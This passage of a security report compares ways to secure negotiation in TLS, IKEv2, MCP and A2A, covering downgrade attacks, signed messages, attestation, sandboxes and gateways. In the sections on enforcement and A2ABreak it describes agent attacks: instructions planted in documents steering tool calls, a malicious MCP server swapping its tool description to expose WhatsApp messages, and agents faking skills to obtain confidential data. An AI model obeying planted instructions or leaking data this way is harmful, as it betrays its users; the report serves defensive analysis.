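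Waiting also makes a protection harder to require, because products without it accumulate, and in MCP's case they accumulate quickly. A new mandatory protection would break any product that lacked it. The maintainers do not intend breaking changes to be the norm after the July 2026 revision, and they expect developers to adopt future revisions without rewriting the basic parts of their code. That revision was probably the easiest time to require more protections, since many products had to change anyway. The maintainers used it to add the issuer check, but they left authorization optional and user confirmation a recommendation.

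## The case for keeping choice and securing the negotiation

Products will keep supporting several modes for years, because their users can't all upgrade at once. People who want to secure the negotiation accept this, and argue that choice is safe as long as neither party can be deceived about what the other offered, since two honest parties will then settle on the best mode they share. In *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols*, Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues (2016) propose that whoever configures a product should be able to prevent an attack on one mode just by switching off the settings that lead to it. A company could then protect its own connections without waiting for everyone else to delete old code.

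TLS took about twenty years to get close to this goal.

### The Finished message

In TLS 1.2 and earlier, the transcript check at the end of the handshake is the Finished message. Each party computes a digest of its own record of the handshake messages. A digest is a short value that changes completely if any part of the input changes. The party then combines the digest with the newly agreed master secret to produce a code, which it sends to the other party.

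Suppose a client and a server both support a strong mode S and a weak mode W, and an attacker deletes S from the client's offer. The digests here are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| | Client's record | Server's record |
|---|---|---|
| Client's offer | S, W | W |
| Server's choice | W | W |
| Digest | 4e91 | b07c |

The client sends a code based on 4e91. The server expects one based on b07c, so the codes don't match and the server ends the connection. To hide the change, the attacker would have to replace the client's code with one based on b07c, which requires the master secret.

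However, the parties derive the master secret using the mode the attacker picked. The Finished message therefore works well when W is only somewhat weaker than S, but fails when the parties need it most, when W is weak enough to break during the handshake, as in Logjam.

The digest can also be too weak. Bhargavan and colleagues point out that TLS 1.1 relies on the old hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 for its keys and digests, and that TLS 1.2 still permits signatures based on MD5. These weaknesses have led to downgrade and impersonation attacks.

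### A signal for retries

The Finished message can't detect an unnecessary retry. *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller and Langley, 2015) standardised the signal that the POODLE researchers had proposed for this case.

The signal, TLS_FALLBACK_SCSV, is an entry in the client's list of cipher suites that does not correspond to a real suite. The client adds it when offering a version lower than the highest it supports. If a server receives the signal and supports a higher version than the one offered, it MUST refuse the connection. For example, a browser that supports TLS 1.2 might retry with TLS 1.1 and include the signal. A server that supports TLS 1.2 refuses because the retry was unnecessary. A server that supports nothing above TLS 1.1 continues with the connection, as does an old server that does not recognize the signal.

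An attacker can't simply delete the signal, because the Finished message covers the list of suites. So the defence works only if the older version has a Finished message that the attacker can't forge.

Clients SHOULD send the signal, but they don't have to. Moeller and Langley explain that when a new version of TLS is just coming into use, a client may reasonably choose to fall back smoothly by one version rather than risk not connecting. They strongly recommend the signal for any fallback to SSL 3.0, but warn that it is no substitute for servers that handle version negotiation properly.

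The signal can also cause problems for honest users. A brief network fault may trigger a retry, which the server then refuses, so the client has to try again with its highest protocol version. If an operator upgrades a group of machines one at a time, the new machines may refuse retries that the old ones made necessary. The safe order is to install the new software everywhere with the new protocol version switched off, and to switch it on only after the last old machine has been upgraded.

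MCP's versioning rules include no such signal. When a dual-era server receives the old opening handshake, it serves the client under an older revision, whether the client is old or has fallen back. If the maintainers added a signal, operators with many machines would have to introduce it in the same order, since any machine may answer any request.

### What TLS 1.3 signs

In TLS 1.3, the server uses its certificate's private key to sign a digest of the whole handshake so far. In the example above, it would sign b07c. The client would check the signature against its own digest, 4e91, and end the connection when the check failed. Breaking W no longer helps the attacker, because the server's private key existed before the negotiation and does not depend on its outcome.

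Bhargavan and colleagues studied Draft 10 of TLS 1.3 and found that an attacker could still push a client and server down to TLS 1.2, where the signature covers much less. They also found a gap within TLS 1.3 itself. If the server asked the client to start again with different Diffie-Hellman parameters, both parties restarted the digest, so it no longer covered the client's first offer.

Draft 11 of TLS 1.3 added two fixes, designed with members of the IETF's TLS working group. First, the client and server now continue the digest of their handshake messages when the client starts again. Second, the server puts a marker for its highest supported version in the random value it sends at the start of every handshake, even if it then chooses an older version. In TLS 1.2 and earlier, the server's signature on a Diffie-Hellman exchange covers this random value, though not the cipher suite, so an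 attacker can't remove the marker without invalidating the signature. If a client offers TLS 1.3 but receives TLS 1.2 with a marker for 1.3, it detects the downgrade and stops. Older clients treat the value as an ordinary random number. Kocher had used much the same technique in the 1990s, except that the client inserted the marker instead of the server.

The marker works only if the server signs its random value, which it doesn't do in RSA key exchange, so the proof that the marker works assumes that client and server use only Diffie-Hellman. When the IETF deprecated RSA key exchange for TLS 1.2 in July 2026, it removed an old mode and also made the negotiation between versions safer. Removing old modes and securing the negotiation therefore depend on each other more than supporters of either approach tend to admit.

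Adding such protections late has its own risks. In RSA key exchange, clients included the newest protocol version they supported inside the encrypted secret so that servers could detect a downgrade. Bhargavan and colleagues recount that many servers revealed whether that version was the expected one, and an attacker could use their responses to decrypt secrets.

### A definition of downgrade security

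Before 2016, most proofs about protocols such as TLS considered one mode at a time or assumed that both parties had only secure settings. They therefore missed attacks in which one party also supports a weak mode. Bhargavan and colleagues wrote a definition that covers the negotiation itself. It has four parts:

- Each party has a configuration, which lists the modes it accepts and the keys it trusts. Call the client's c and the server's s.
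- Nego(c, s) is the mode the two would choose if nobody interfered.
- DP(c, s) is true for the pairs of configurations that the protocol is supposed to protect.
- Two sessions, one at each end, are partners if they share a unique identifier. In TLS, this can be the pair of random values that client and server exchange.

A completed session that has a partner has been downgraded if DP(c, s) is true but the session's mode is not Nego(c, s). In the example, Nego(c, s) is S, so a session that completes in mode W has been downgraded. A protocol is downgrade secure if an attacker has only a negligible chance of causing a downgrade.

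For SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote machines, DP depends only on a party's own configuration. A party that insists on authentication, accepts only honest keys and allows only strong signature algorithms is safe whatever weak modes the other party supports. For TLS 1.2, DP has to exclude weak algorithms on both sides, so a client that disables them gets little protection if the server still allows them.

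The definition also comes with a simpler requirement that a party never end up in a mode it has switched off. FREAK violated this requirement because faulty browsers accepted export keys they had not asked for, a kind of bug that no negotiation design can prevent.

The most important theorem for this debate concerns weak modes that two parties support but would never choose on their own. If the protocol is downgrade secure and the parties' configurations satisfy the downgrade-protection predicate (DP), those modes do not affect authentication, even when an attacker is present. This contradicts the claim that an available weak mode is always dangerous.

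| Protocol | Downgrade secure? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SSH version 2, with public keys for both parties | Yes | Both parties sign all the messages that determine the mode |
| TLS 1.0 to 1.2 | Not in general | The server's signature leaves out the cipher suite, and the Finished message depends on the negotiated key |
| TLS 1.3, Draft 10 | Only in part | The signature protects the cipher suite, but not the choice between 1.3 and older versions |
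| TLS 1.3 with both fixes | Yes, for clients, with Diffie-Hellman only | The signature covers retries, and the marker protects the version |
| IKEv2, which sets up keys for virtual private networks | No | The responding party does not sign the offer it received |
| ZRTP, for encrypted internet calls | No | Callers compare a short string to detect tampering, but the string does not cover the choice of version |

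When a client connects to a server using only TLS 1.3, the attacker's chance of success is at most n²/2¹⁹³, plus the chances of finding two different handshakes with the same digest and of forging a signature. The first term is the chance that two of the n sessions use the same random value. With a trillion sessions, that term is less than one in 10³⁴. If client and server both use the marker, a client that also supports older versions is about as safe as one that supports only TLS 1.3.

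However, the proofs have limits. The SSH proof assumes that servers require public keys, and does not cover an attacker who gets a client to log in with a password instead. The TLS proofs assume that nobody uses the same RSA key for both signing and encryption. A server that shares its key with an SSL 2.0 server breaks that assumption, so the theorem does not cover DROWN. Bhargavan and colleagues also extracted the core of each protocol by hand, and their proofs apply to the specifications, not to actual software.

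### The repair of IKEv2

IKEv2 shows how small the difference between a secure and an insecure design can be. Each party signs the opening message it sent but not the one it received, so the responder never confirms which offer reached it.

*Downgrade Prevention for the Internet Key Exchange Protocol Version 2 (IKEv2)* (Smyslov and Patton, 2026) describes an extension in which both parties authenticate both opening messages. Each party that supports the extension announces it, and the responder does so whether or not it saw an announcement from the initiator. If both support the extension and an attacker deletes either announcement, the parties authenticate different data and the connection fails. This is a useful model for optional protections in general, because an attacker on the network cannot make two parties that support the extension connect without it.

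By August 2026, ten years after researchers described the weakness, the IETF had approved the working group's document, which was awaiting publication. It took this long because people had regarded algorithms as either secure or broken, so administrators could just disable the broken ones. The choice between algorithms matters more during the move to post-quantum cryptography, because old and new ones have to coexist.

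The extension protects a connection only if both parties support it and the attacker lacks at least one of their long-term keys. Smyslov and Patton therefore advise operators who rely on it to set a policy that requires it and to abort any connection without it. They give the same advice about another defence, which mixes an extra shared secret into the keys, because the parties negotiate whether to use that secret and an attacker could interfere with that too.

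### Weak counterparts and first contact

If a server supports only W, then Nego(c, s) is W, and even a perfectly secure negotiation will select W. The client can accept W or refuse to connect. Checking the transcript can't make the server support anything stronger, so someone still has to decide on a minimum.

A dishonest counterpart can get the same result by claiming to support only W. Transcript binding establishes what the other party offered, which may be less than it supports. This matters little in TLS, where a bank has no reason to understate its encryption, but more for safety constraints. A shop's agent might well prefer customers without a spending cap, and could claim not to support the extension for caps. The definition also assumes that the parties would agree on the best mode if no attacker interfered, but a shop and its customer may disagree about whether a cap is an improvement.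 The customer's agent needs its own rule for when to end the negotiation.

Binding also needs a key that the attacker does not control. Bhargavan and colleagues note that if both parties accept a mode with no security at all, cryptography offers no sound way to stop an attacker from pushing them into it. The problem is hardest at first contact, because a client that has never dealt with a server doesn't know which protections to expect. If it is willing to continue without them, their absence looks normal.

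The move to post-quantum certificates raises this problem. Websites will keep traditional certificates for old browsers, and new browsers will accept them from old websites. An attacker who could forge traditional signatures could then impersonate a site to a browser that supports both kinds of certificate. The signature in the TLS 1.3 handshake would not prevent this, because the attacker could forge it too.

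Sheffer and Reddy (2026), in *PQC Continuity*, propose that browsers remember which servers have moved. It works like this:

1. The browser indicates in its first message that it supports the scheme.
2. A server with a post-quantum certificate replies with a number of seconds, which is how long it promises to keep using such certificates.
3. The browser stores the promise once the handshake has succeeded.
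4. Until the promise expires, the browser rejects any certificate chain from that server that is not post-quantum throughout.

A server can withdraw its commitment to use a post-quantum certificate by sending a duration of zero, but only in a handshake that the browser accepts. Browsers already store a similar commitment, HSTS, to use encryption. Sheffer and Reddy suggest that operators start with a one-day commitment and lengthen it once everything works, because a server that loses its post-quantum certificate during a long commitment will lock out its visitors.

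The browser is protected only after it has reached the real server once, because an attacker who controls the first connection can keep it from learning about the promise. In slides for an IETF meeting, Sheffer and Reddy called the scheme "a mitigation, not a complete fix". They first posted it in October 2025, and no working group has adopted it. They had in mind an attacker with a secret quantum computer, but the defence would be just as useful against someone who had found a mathematical way to forge traditional signatures. That possibility seems less far-fetched since the warnings of December 2026.

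Under the Model Context Protocol's versioning rules, clients remember whether a server is modern or legacy. This saves time, but clients don't hold the server to what they remember.

### MCPS, a proposal for MCP

In March 2026, Raza Sharif of CyberSecAI proposed adding transcript binding to MCP. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) describes a layer of signatures around MCP's ordinary messages. Each client or server has a passport, a signed document that links its public key to its name and web address. A trust authority issues the passport, much as a certificate authority vouches for a website, though any organisation can run its own trust authority. The parties sign every message, and servers can also sign their tool definitions so that clients can detect changes.

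MCPS has five trust levels.

| Level | Who vouches for the passport | What the parties check |
|---|---|---|
| L0, None | Nobody, or only its holder | Nothing |
| L1, Signed | Any trust authority | Signatures on messages |
| L2, Verified | An authority that the checking party trusts | The same as L1 |
| L3, Strict | As L2, and the authority has confirmed that the holder controls its web address | Signatures on tool definitions as well |
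| L4, Full | As L3, and the authority has audited the agent's security | Each other's identity, and whether the authority has revoked the passport |

A party can't raise its own level by claiming a higher one in its passport, and a party that signs its own passport always counts as L0. The rules aren't entirely consistent, since L1 accepts any authority, yet a passport that claims L4 drops to L0 if it comes from an unknown authority. At L4, a party that can't reach the passport revocation service must fail closed.

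The client sends the highest level it supports, and the server sends the lowest it will accept. The server MUST reject a client whose highest level is below that minimum. Both parties then compute a digest of the client's opening request and the server's reply, sign it with their passport keys and exchange the signed digests. If the digests differ, they end the connection. This step is closer to the signature in TLS 1.3 than to the Finished message, Sharif's comparison, because the passport keys exist before the negotiation starts.

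Remote MCP connections normally run inside TLS, which stops a network attacker from changing the offer. But TLS protects a message only between the two ends of a connection, and a company may route its agents through a gateway that decrypts and forwards messages. Signing the messages themselves would let the client and server detect changes made along the way.

MCPS is designed to work with products that lack it, which ignore the field it adds to each message. If a server's reply contains no sign of MCPS, the client must either continue at L0 (fail open) or disconnect (fail closed), depending on the minimum its operator has set. As with the IKEv2 extension, operators who depend on the protection have to require it, and their clients will then reject every server that hasn't adopted MCPS.

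The draft allows only one signature algorithm, ECDSA with the curve P-256, so the parties have none to negotiate. This sensibly keeps the design simple, but P-256 is a 256-bit elliptic curve, the kind that Valsorda suspects led to the December 2026 warnings. If he is right, MCPS would need a new algorithm before the first was widely deployed. Sharif left room for this by letting the parties negotiate the MCPS version, and advised developers not to hard-code P-256.

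A valid signature shows who wrote a tool's definition, but Sharif states explicitly that it does not show the tool is safe. The operator of a malicious server can sign malicious definitions. MCPS also has no rules about user confirmation or spending caps. It could protect a negotiation about such constraints from interference, but someone would first have to write them.

The proposal has no official standing. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and the IETF's status page listed *MCPS* as an individual document outside its publication streams. It does not come from MCP's maintainers. The March version was due to expire on 14 September 2026.

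### Binding without a handshake

MCPS negotiates during MCP's opening handshake, which the maintainers removed in July 2026, four months after Sharif published the draft. As written, the draft therefore works only with older revisions of MCP. A client that required MCPS would have to use one of those revisions and would lose newer rules such as the issuer check.

Signatures could still secure the negotiation if each request had its own small transcript. A modern client states its version and capabilities in every request, so a signature over the whole request would also cover the offer. The server would need to sign its reply together with a digest of the request it received. Otherwise the protocol would repeat the fault in IKEv2, where the responding party never confirmed which offer had reached it.

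Protection against replayed messages would be harder to keep. Every MCPS message carries a unique number, and the recipient keeps a list of recent numbers so it can reject repeats. Since any of an operator's machines can now answer any request, those machines would have to share the list. The maintainers removed the handshake largely so that operators would no longer have to share such records between machines.

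## The case for enforcing safety outside the protocol

Even a perfectly secure negotiation only establishes what two parties have agreed to do. A client can agree to ask its user before every payment, sign that promise, and then never ask. People who want to enforce safety outside the protocol argue that the most important safety constraints concern what an agent, or the application that runs it, does internally, which no message can guarantee. They therefore want to enforce these constraints where the action can be stopped, whether in the application, a gateway that the agent's traffic passes through, or the operating system.

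MCP's maintainers accept much of this argument. In their overview of the November 2025 revision, they acknowledge that MCP cannot enforce its own security principles and list five things that developers SHOULD do instead, starting with building consent into their applications.

The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guide published in May for organisations that use MCP, quotes the same admission and tells them to go beyond the protocol's suggestions. The agency thought MCP had spread faster than its security model had developed, and that its security depended on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". It also wanted the protocol itself to improve, so it asked for clearer specifications and suggested extending MCP with signed messages that expire.

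The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose contributors include staff from Anthropic, Google and IBM, had given similar advice in January. CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) sorts nearly forty threats into twelve categories and matches them with controls, most of which developers and operators have to apply themselves. One of the threats is overreliance on the language model, where a developer builds a powerful tool and assumes the model will use it sensibly.

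### What the other party can check

Some protections leave evidence that the other party can verify, but when a protection runs entirely at one end, the other party learns of it only if someone reports it.

| Protection | What the other party can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on a message or agent card | Who signed it, and that nobody has changed it since | That the content is true |
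| Token meant for one server | The server can check whether the token is meant for it | That the client keeps the token safe |
| Protocol version | The version stated in the request | That the software follows that version's rules |
| Rate limit | A client can send calls until the server refuses | That the server limits everyone else too |
| Software that a server runs | With attestation, that it matches a known version | That the known version is safe |
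| Filtering of tool output | The output that arrives | That the server filtered it |
| Logging | Nothing, unless the other party shares its log | That the log exists and is complete |
| User confirmation | That a message reports an approval | That anyone asked the user |

MCP's use of MUST and SHOULD does not follow this division. Servers MUST clean up the output of their tools, although a client can't tell cleaned output from output that never needed cleaning. MCP's *Security Best Practices* also requires some servers that connect clients to another company's service to get the user's consent for each client separately. Otherwise, consent that the user gave for one client could let in an attacker's client. The other company has no obvious way to check that the server asked.

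A MUST of this kind still has some value because it specifies what developers must build and lets a customer or auditor check the product against it. But nothing happens automatically when a developer ignores it, whereas a server can immediately reject a token meant for another recipient.

*MCP Security Considerations* (2026), an individual proposal from June, describes how the application trusts the server to limit what its tools do, while the server trusts that a request comes from an authorised application that has vetted the inputs. Both assumptions often fail. A language model writes the inputs to a tool call, so anyone who can influence what the model reads, for example by planting instructions in a document, may be able to influence those inputs. The proposal therefore requires servers to treat all of them as untrusted, which a server can do without the client's help.

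Designers can sometimes move a constraint to a party that can check it. If a customer's agent enforces its own spending cap, a shop can't tell whether the agent stays within it. If the customer's bank sets the cap on the card instead, the bank sees every payment made with that card and can refuse one that goes over, whatever the agent or the shop claims. This works well for money because payments already go through a bank. A rule such as "don't email my colleagues without asking" is harder to move, since the mail service can't check what the user wanted.

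### A required "user approved this" field

Suppose that a future revision of MCP required every request to make a payment to include a field called "user approved this", and required servers to reject payments without it. A $400 payment would then work like this:

1. The model decides to pay, and the application prepares the request.
2. The application shows the user the amount and the recipient, and the user clicks "approve".
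3. The application fills in the field, signs the whole request and sends it.
4. The server checks the field and the signature, and makes the payment.

The server has no view of step 2. An application that skips it can send exactly the same request.

The requirement would still help. Applications that didn't support the field would fail closed, because servers would refuse their payments. Developers could no longer leave out confirmation by accident, since they would have to write code to fill in the field, and filling it in without asking for approval would be a false statement. The signature would be useful in a dispute because it would tie that statement to one application and one payment, so a claim of approval for $400 could not later be denied or reused for $4,000.

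The field would not show that a person saw the request, that the amount on the screen matched the amount in the message, or that the person read it before clicking. An application could also fill in the field because its user had turned off the prompts months earlier. CoSAI reports that MCP applications generally let users turn off prompts.

MCP's existing way for a server to ask the user a question has the same limit. In the example on the Model Context Protocol tools page, the client returns the user's answer with the word "accept", which a program can supply as easily as a person. A demonstration on the Agentic AI Foundation website signs the data that the client must return with the answer. The signature lets the server detect changes to that data, but it doesn't show who answered.

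CoSAI suggests two remedies for organisations that can't accept the risk. They can use applications that keep the prompt on and don't let ordinary users turn it off, or they can have the server ask for confirmation. The first should work well for a company that manages its employees' computers, but a server that deals with the public can't control its customers' settings. The second still depends on the client to show the question to a person. A bank could avoid this by asking the customer through its own phone app, which the agent does not control. That would be much better evidence of approval and would not depend on the field in the MCP message.

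Even genuine approval can offer little protection. CoSAI lists prompt fatigue as a separate threat. The NSA also warns that a server can often change what it does, or what data it uses, after the user approves it, without a new prompt. It cites a demonstration in which a malicious server gave its tool a harmless description at installation and changed it after the second use. The new description led the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages, which came from a different server that the user had good reason to trust.

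### Attestation

Remote attestation can let a client check some of a server's claims about its internal conduct. The server runs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program even from the machine's owner. The hardware computes a digest of the running program's code and signs it. The client compares this digest with that of a version it knows, and can refuse to deal with the server if they differ.

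If the known version records every tool call, a client that has checked the measurement has good reason to believe that the server records its calls. CoSAI recommends the technique for both MCP clients and MCP servers. It would detect when someone had replaced a server with a modified copy, and make it harder for a dishonest administrator to read or change the data.

According to CoSAI, attestation does not protect against flaws in the code or certain physical attacks on the hardware, and the system needs other controls to check the attestations and deliver secrets safely. Someone also has to examine the code and publish the expected measurement, and repeat this after every update. That is practical for a small program that enforces a spending cap, but much less so for an agent whose behaviour depends on a language model, because the client can know exactly which model is running and still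 not know what it will do next.

A2A makes attestation harder because it deliberately hides an agent's internal workings, partly to protect companies' intellectual property. A company could publish a measurement without publishing the code, but its clients would then need an auditor they trust to tell them what the measured program does. Attestation could at best show that the application contains a user confirmation prompt.

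The Model Context Protocol (MCP) may adopt something similar. The charter of its Security Interest Group, which reviews threats and passes proposals to the relevant working groups, covers attestation and tamper-evident records of tool calls.

### Sandboxes and permissions

An operating system can limit a program without the program's cooperation. A sandbox restricts which files a program can open and which computers it can contact. If a tool that searches the user's files has no network access, it can't directly send those files to a stranger, even if malicious instructions lead the model to request it. This restriction doesn't require either party to trust a message.

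The NSA advises isolating each tool with the security features built into Windows and Linux, and blocking access to files or networks the tool does not need. CoSAI wants a sandbox around every MCP server that opens files, runs commands or makes network connections. It warns that containers, a popular way of packaging servers, are not a strong security boundary by themselves.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not isolate local servers, which may have the same access to the computer as the applications that start them. Its *Security Policy* states that the local connection "is not a sandbox" and leaves isolation to whoever deploys the server. The maintainers reason that starting a malicious local server already allows it to run any code.

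The July 2026 revision also deprecated Roots, which let a client tell a server which folders to work in. CoSAI had listed Roots among the controls for keeping servers out of other files, but a server could ignore the list. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, developers now pass folder names as ordinary tool inputs or put them in the server's settings. Neither replacement stops a malicious server from accessing other folders, so a user who needs a firm limit still needs a sandbox.

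Sandboxes work less well when permitted and forbidden actions look the same to the operating system. The NSA describes tools that had access to all of a user's private and public projects on GitHub, a site where developers store code. A malicious or compromised tool could copy private code into a public project. Both projects are on the same site, so a sandbox that allowed connections to GitHub would have allowed this too. GitHub could have blocked the copying if the tool's access token had covered only one project. CoSAI likewise recommends tools with a single narrow purpose, such as one that runs a prepared database query instead of any query the model writes.

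### Gateways

A company's gateway handles each request before the server does, so it can refuse calls to unapproved servers, hold a large payment until a manager approves it, or limit how often an agent may call a tool. It can also keep a log that doesn't rely on the client or server to report truthfully. CoSAI recommends gateways mainly for logging, since a company can then build it once instead of adding it to every component.

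Until recently, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) made it awkward to enforce safety outside the protocol. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, developers would typically connect a dozen servers to their coding agents before anyone responsible for the company's systems could ask about them. The July 2026 revision requires HTTP requests to name the method and the tool in their headers, according to the MCP release announcement. A gateway can therefore decide whether to allow a request without reading the rest of it.

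Servers can also mark individual inputs for clients to copy into the headers. If a payment tool marked the amount, a gateway could block payments above a limit. Marked inputs have to be text, whole numbers or true-or-false values, so the amount would probably be in cents. The Model Context Protocol tools page advises against marking passwords or personal data, because every device that handles the request can read its headers.

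A gateway enforces a company's rules outside the protocol, but relies on the protocol to make requests readable. If each application could put the tool's name anywhere in a request, or leave it out, a gateway would need a separate way to read each application's requests. People who want enforcement outside the protocol therefore have reason to support some mandatory rules within it, particularly rules about what a request must disclose.

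Gateways have gaps too. A network gateway can't inspect calls to local servers, and employees may be able to bypass it unless the company blocks direct connections. If a gateway reads only a request's headers, it also relies on them to match the body. The security company Akamai has warned that mismatches could let requests bypass security controls, SecurityWeek reports. A tool's name may also reveal little about its effect, since a general database tool can look up an address or delete every customer record.

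The NSA considers proxies that understand MCP, meaning programs that inspect and forward its messages, limited and still maturing, and advises particular care with sensitive data. It is more confident about ordinary filtering proxies, an older and cruder technology that restricts which outside addresses a company's systems can reach. MCP's maintainers seem to favor the newer kind. The charter of their Model Context Protocol Security Interest Group calls interceptors, components that inspect messages in transit, the "primary enforcement point" for security decisions while agents are running.

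### A2ABreak

An operator can enforce a rule only with the necessary information. *A2ABreak*, a paper from Purdue University and the University of Texas at Dallas, identifies several cases in which A2A doesn't supply that information.

They assumed an attacker who has logged in properly and sends only messages that A2A allows. They also assumed that everyone follows every MUST and SHOULD and switches on every optional safeguard, including signed agent cards. Any attack that still works must then exploit something missing from the specification. Their method had four steps:

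1. Language models extracted 929 rules and definitions from the specification and checked them against its text.
2. From the 283 that describe how an interaction moves forward, the models built a map of A2A with 37 states, such as a task waiting for input, and 76 transitions between them.
3. The models searched the map for missing protections, then tried to refute each candidate by finding a rule that would prevent the attack.
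4. Three of the researchers reviewed the surviving candidates by hand.

The search produced 17 candidates, and the automated check rejected one. The researchers confirmed 11 of the other 16. One was a duplicate, and existing rules already prevented the remaining four. Excluding the duplicate, precision was 73.3% (11 of 15). A language model given only the specification proposed nine attacks, and none passed the same check, so the map helped.

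The precision figure does not account for flaws the search missed. The researchers also report an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with the share of real flaws found. Given the precision figure, that share must have been 100%, presumably of the real flaws among their own candidates, because nobody has a complete list of A2A's flaws.

They discuss three findings in detail.

| Missing property | What can go wrong | Proposed rule |
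|---|---|---|
| Ownership of shared context | An agent may remember a conversation across several tasks, but nothing ties that memory to the client that started it, so another client could learn from it or corrupt it | The agent MUST reject clients that neither own the context nor have the owner's permission |
| Identity across delegation | When agents pass a task along a chain, each knows only the one before it, so a user who gets a request for credentials can't tell which agent wants them | The request MUST include a record of who started the task and who passed it on |
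| Proof of claimed skills | An agent can advertise skills it doesn't have and receive confidential data as a result | A third party MAY vouch for a skill, and clients MUST check this before they delegate a sensitive task |

The other eight include tasks that can stay paused forever, agents that delegate to each other in a circle, and updates that continue after a client has lost access. For the three in the table, the researchers wrote formal models and had a computer search them for violations. With A2A's current protections, the search found a violation in each model, and adding the proposed rule fixed the problem.

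The researchers reported to A2A's maintainers the two findings they considered most severe, on shared context and delegation. The project's technical steering committee is working with the researchers on changes to the specification.

*A2ABreak* weakens the case for keeping A2A's protections optional and encouraging everyone to use them, because it found flaws even under the assumption that everyone did. It also weakens the case for leaving enforcement to operators. *A2ABreak* attributes the flaws to leaving security properties up to each developer, and the main repairs it proposes are new MUST requirements.

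The three repairs depend on the protocol to different degrees. An agent's developer could probably fix the ownership problem alone, by keeping strangers out of stored conversations. Delegation requires every agent in the chain to pass on the record in a form that the next one understands. A gateway at the end of the chain can't reconstruct an identity that an agent dropped three steps earlier. The researchers conclude that the protocol should define this record. Vouching for skills falls somewhere in between. The researchers suggest that an A2A extension could provide it, but acknowledge that this would not show how an agent behaves once it has the data.

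One could dispute whether all 11 are flaws. When the specification vaguely left something to developers, the researchers did not count that as a deliberate choice. Someone who thinks developers should handle conversation ownership might call the missing rule a reasonable division of labour. The researchers also studied the specification rather than products, some of which may already have their own checks.

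### Uneven protection

If each operator decides what to enforce, some will do it well and others hardly at all. The NSA found that many MCP products had no authentication and many kept few or no logs. A bank can afford a gateway, sandboxes and staff to run them, but someone who installs an MCP server at home gets only the protection the application includes.

Careful operators are also exposed to other companies' mistakes, because their agents interact with those companies' systems. CoSAI reports that in May 2025, a flaw in how the software company Asana separated customers' data in its AI features affected up to 1,000 enterprises. Those customers could not have fixed the flaw with their own gateways. A rule in MCP might not have helped either, because the mistake was in how Asana built its service.

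Anthropic and the security company OX Security disagree about whether MCP's design should change to reduce a security risk. OX Security's researchers found that the way MCP handles system commands could let attackers take over as many as 200,000 servers. According to Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026), they raised this with Anthropic several times from November 2025, but the company called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the design. The researchers argued that a single fix to the protocol would have reduced the risk across many software packages. Without one, the developers of each package have to protect it themselves.

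Anthropic's position is easier to defend for a program that a user knowingly starts on their own computer, which is the case MCP's security policy describes. It is weaker when a developer builds a service without realising that text from outsiders can end up in a command, because more guidance will not reach someone who doesn't know there is a problem.

The July 2026 revision probably makes safety vary more between operators. Akamai credits it with removing several old risks, including session hijacking and unsolicited prompts from servers. But developers who need to track a user between requests must now write the code themselves, and Akamai warns that mistakes could expose customer data. Large companies can hire people to review that code, while small ones may well copy it from an example.

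In TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, OX Security's Moshe Siman Tov Bustan proposed blocking arbitrary commands by default and letting developers enable them with a clearly labelled setting. If the maintainers built this default into the official software kits, it would protect people who have no gateway, without requiring either party to verify anything about the other. Developers could still turn it off, but only deliberately, and a reviewer could find the setting in their code.

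## Do optional protections get used?

People who want protections to stay optional expect operators to turn on the ones they need, while supporters of mandates expect many operators to neglect to do so. The older internet provides evidence for both views, since some optional protections reached most of it within a few years and others stayed rare for a decade. Adoption counts for AI agents are newer and harder to interpret.

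### How much email is encrypted

STARTTLS, the command that switches a mail connection to TLS, has been an optional part of email since 2002. The receiving server offers it in a list of features. An attacker who removes it from the list makes the server look like an older one that doesn't support encryption, and the people writing and reading the message see nothing unusual.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), in *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM*, measured how widely mail servers used STARTTLS by analysing their connections with Gmail. From January 2014 to April 2015, the encrypted share rose from 52% to 80% for Gmail's outgoing mail and from 33% to 60% for its incoming mail.

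Most of this growth came from a few large companies. Over three weeks in May 2014, the encrypted share of Gmail's outgoing mail rose from 47% to 71%, probably because Yahoo and Outlook had turned STARTTLS on. Smaller organisations were slower to adopt encryption. Of about 26,000 domains that sent mail to Gmail, only 29% encrypted all of it. The encrypted share was also higher at weekends, when people send less business mail.

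The share fell sharply once, in October 2014, from 73% of outgoing mail to a low of 50%. The researchers suspected that administrators had misconfigured their servers while trying to disable SSL 3.0 because of POODLE. If so, removing a weak mode left some mail unencrypted. But the low point came on the day POODLE became public, when administrators had had little time to change their servers, so there may be another explanation.

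In April 2015 the researchers also tested the mail servers of the million most popular web domains. Of the 792,494 domains with a working mail server, 82% supported STARTTLS, but far fewer had a certificate that proved the server's identity. Only 34% had a trusted certificate that matched the mail server's name, and 0.6% had one that matched the domain in the email address. Hardly any senders checked the certificate, so operators had little reason to get a trusted, matching one.

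Default settings also affected uptake. Postfix and qmail, which ran on about 35% of the mail servers whose software the researchers could identify, sent all mail in plain text by default. Postfix did accept encrypted mail by default, because its installer automatically created a certificate. All five of the most popular mail programs fell back to plain text when STARTTLS was missing.

### Networks that removed STARTTLS

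Durumeric and colleagues also looked for networks that interfered with STARTTLS. They sent the command to mail servers across the public internet. Many servers repeat an unrecognised command in their error message, so the researchers could see what had arrived. Some servers had received a row of Xs instead of STARTTLS. In other cases, something on the network had overwritten STARTTLS in the server's list of features. The study found 41,405 affected servers, but the true number was probably higher because only 14% of the servers that failed to start TLS repeated the command.

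The interference affected little of the world's email, but it was common in some countries. In one week of April 2015, it affected 96% of the mail Gmail received from Tunisia, and 20% to 26% of the mail from each of Iraq, Papua New Guinea, Nepal, Kenya, Uganda and Lesotho.

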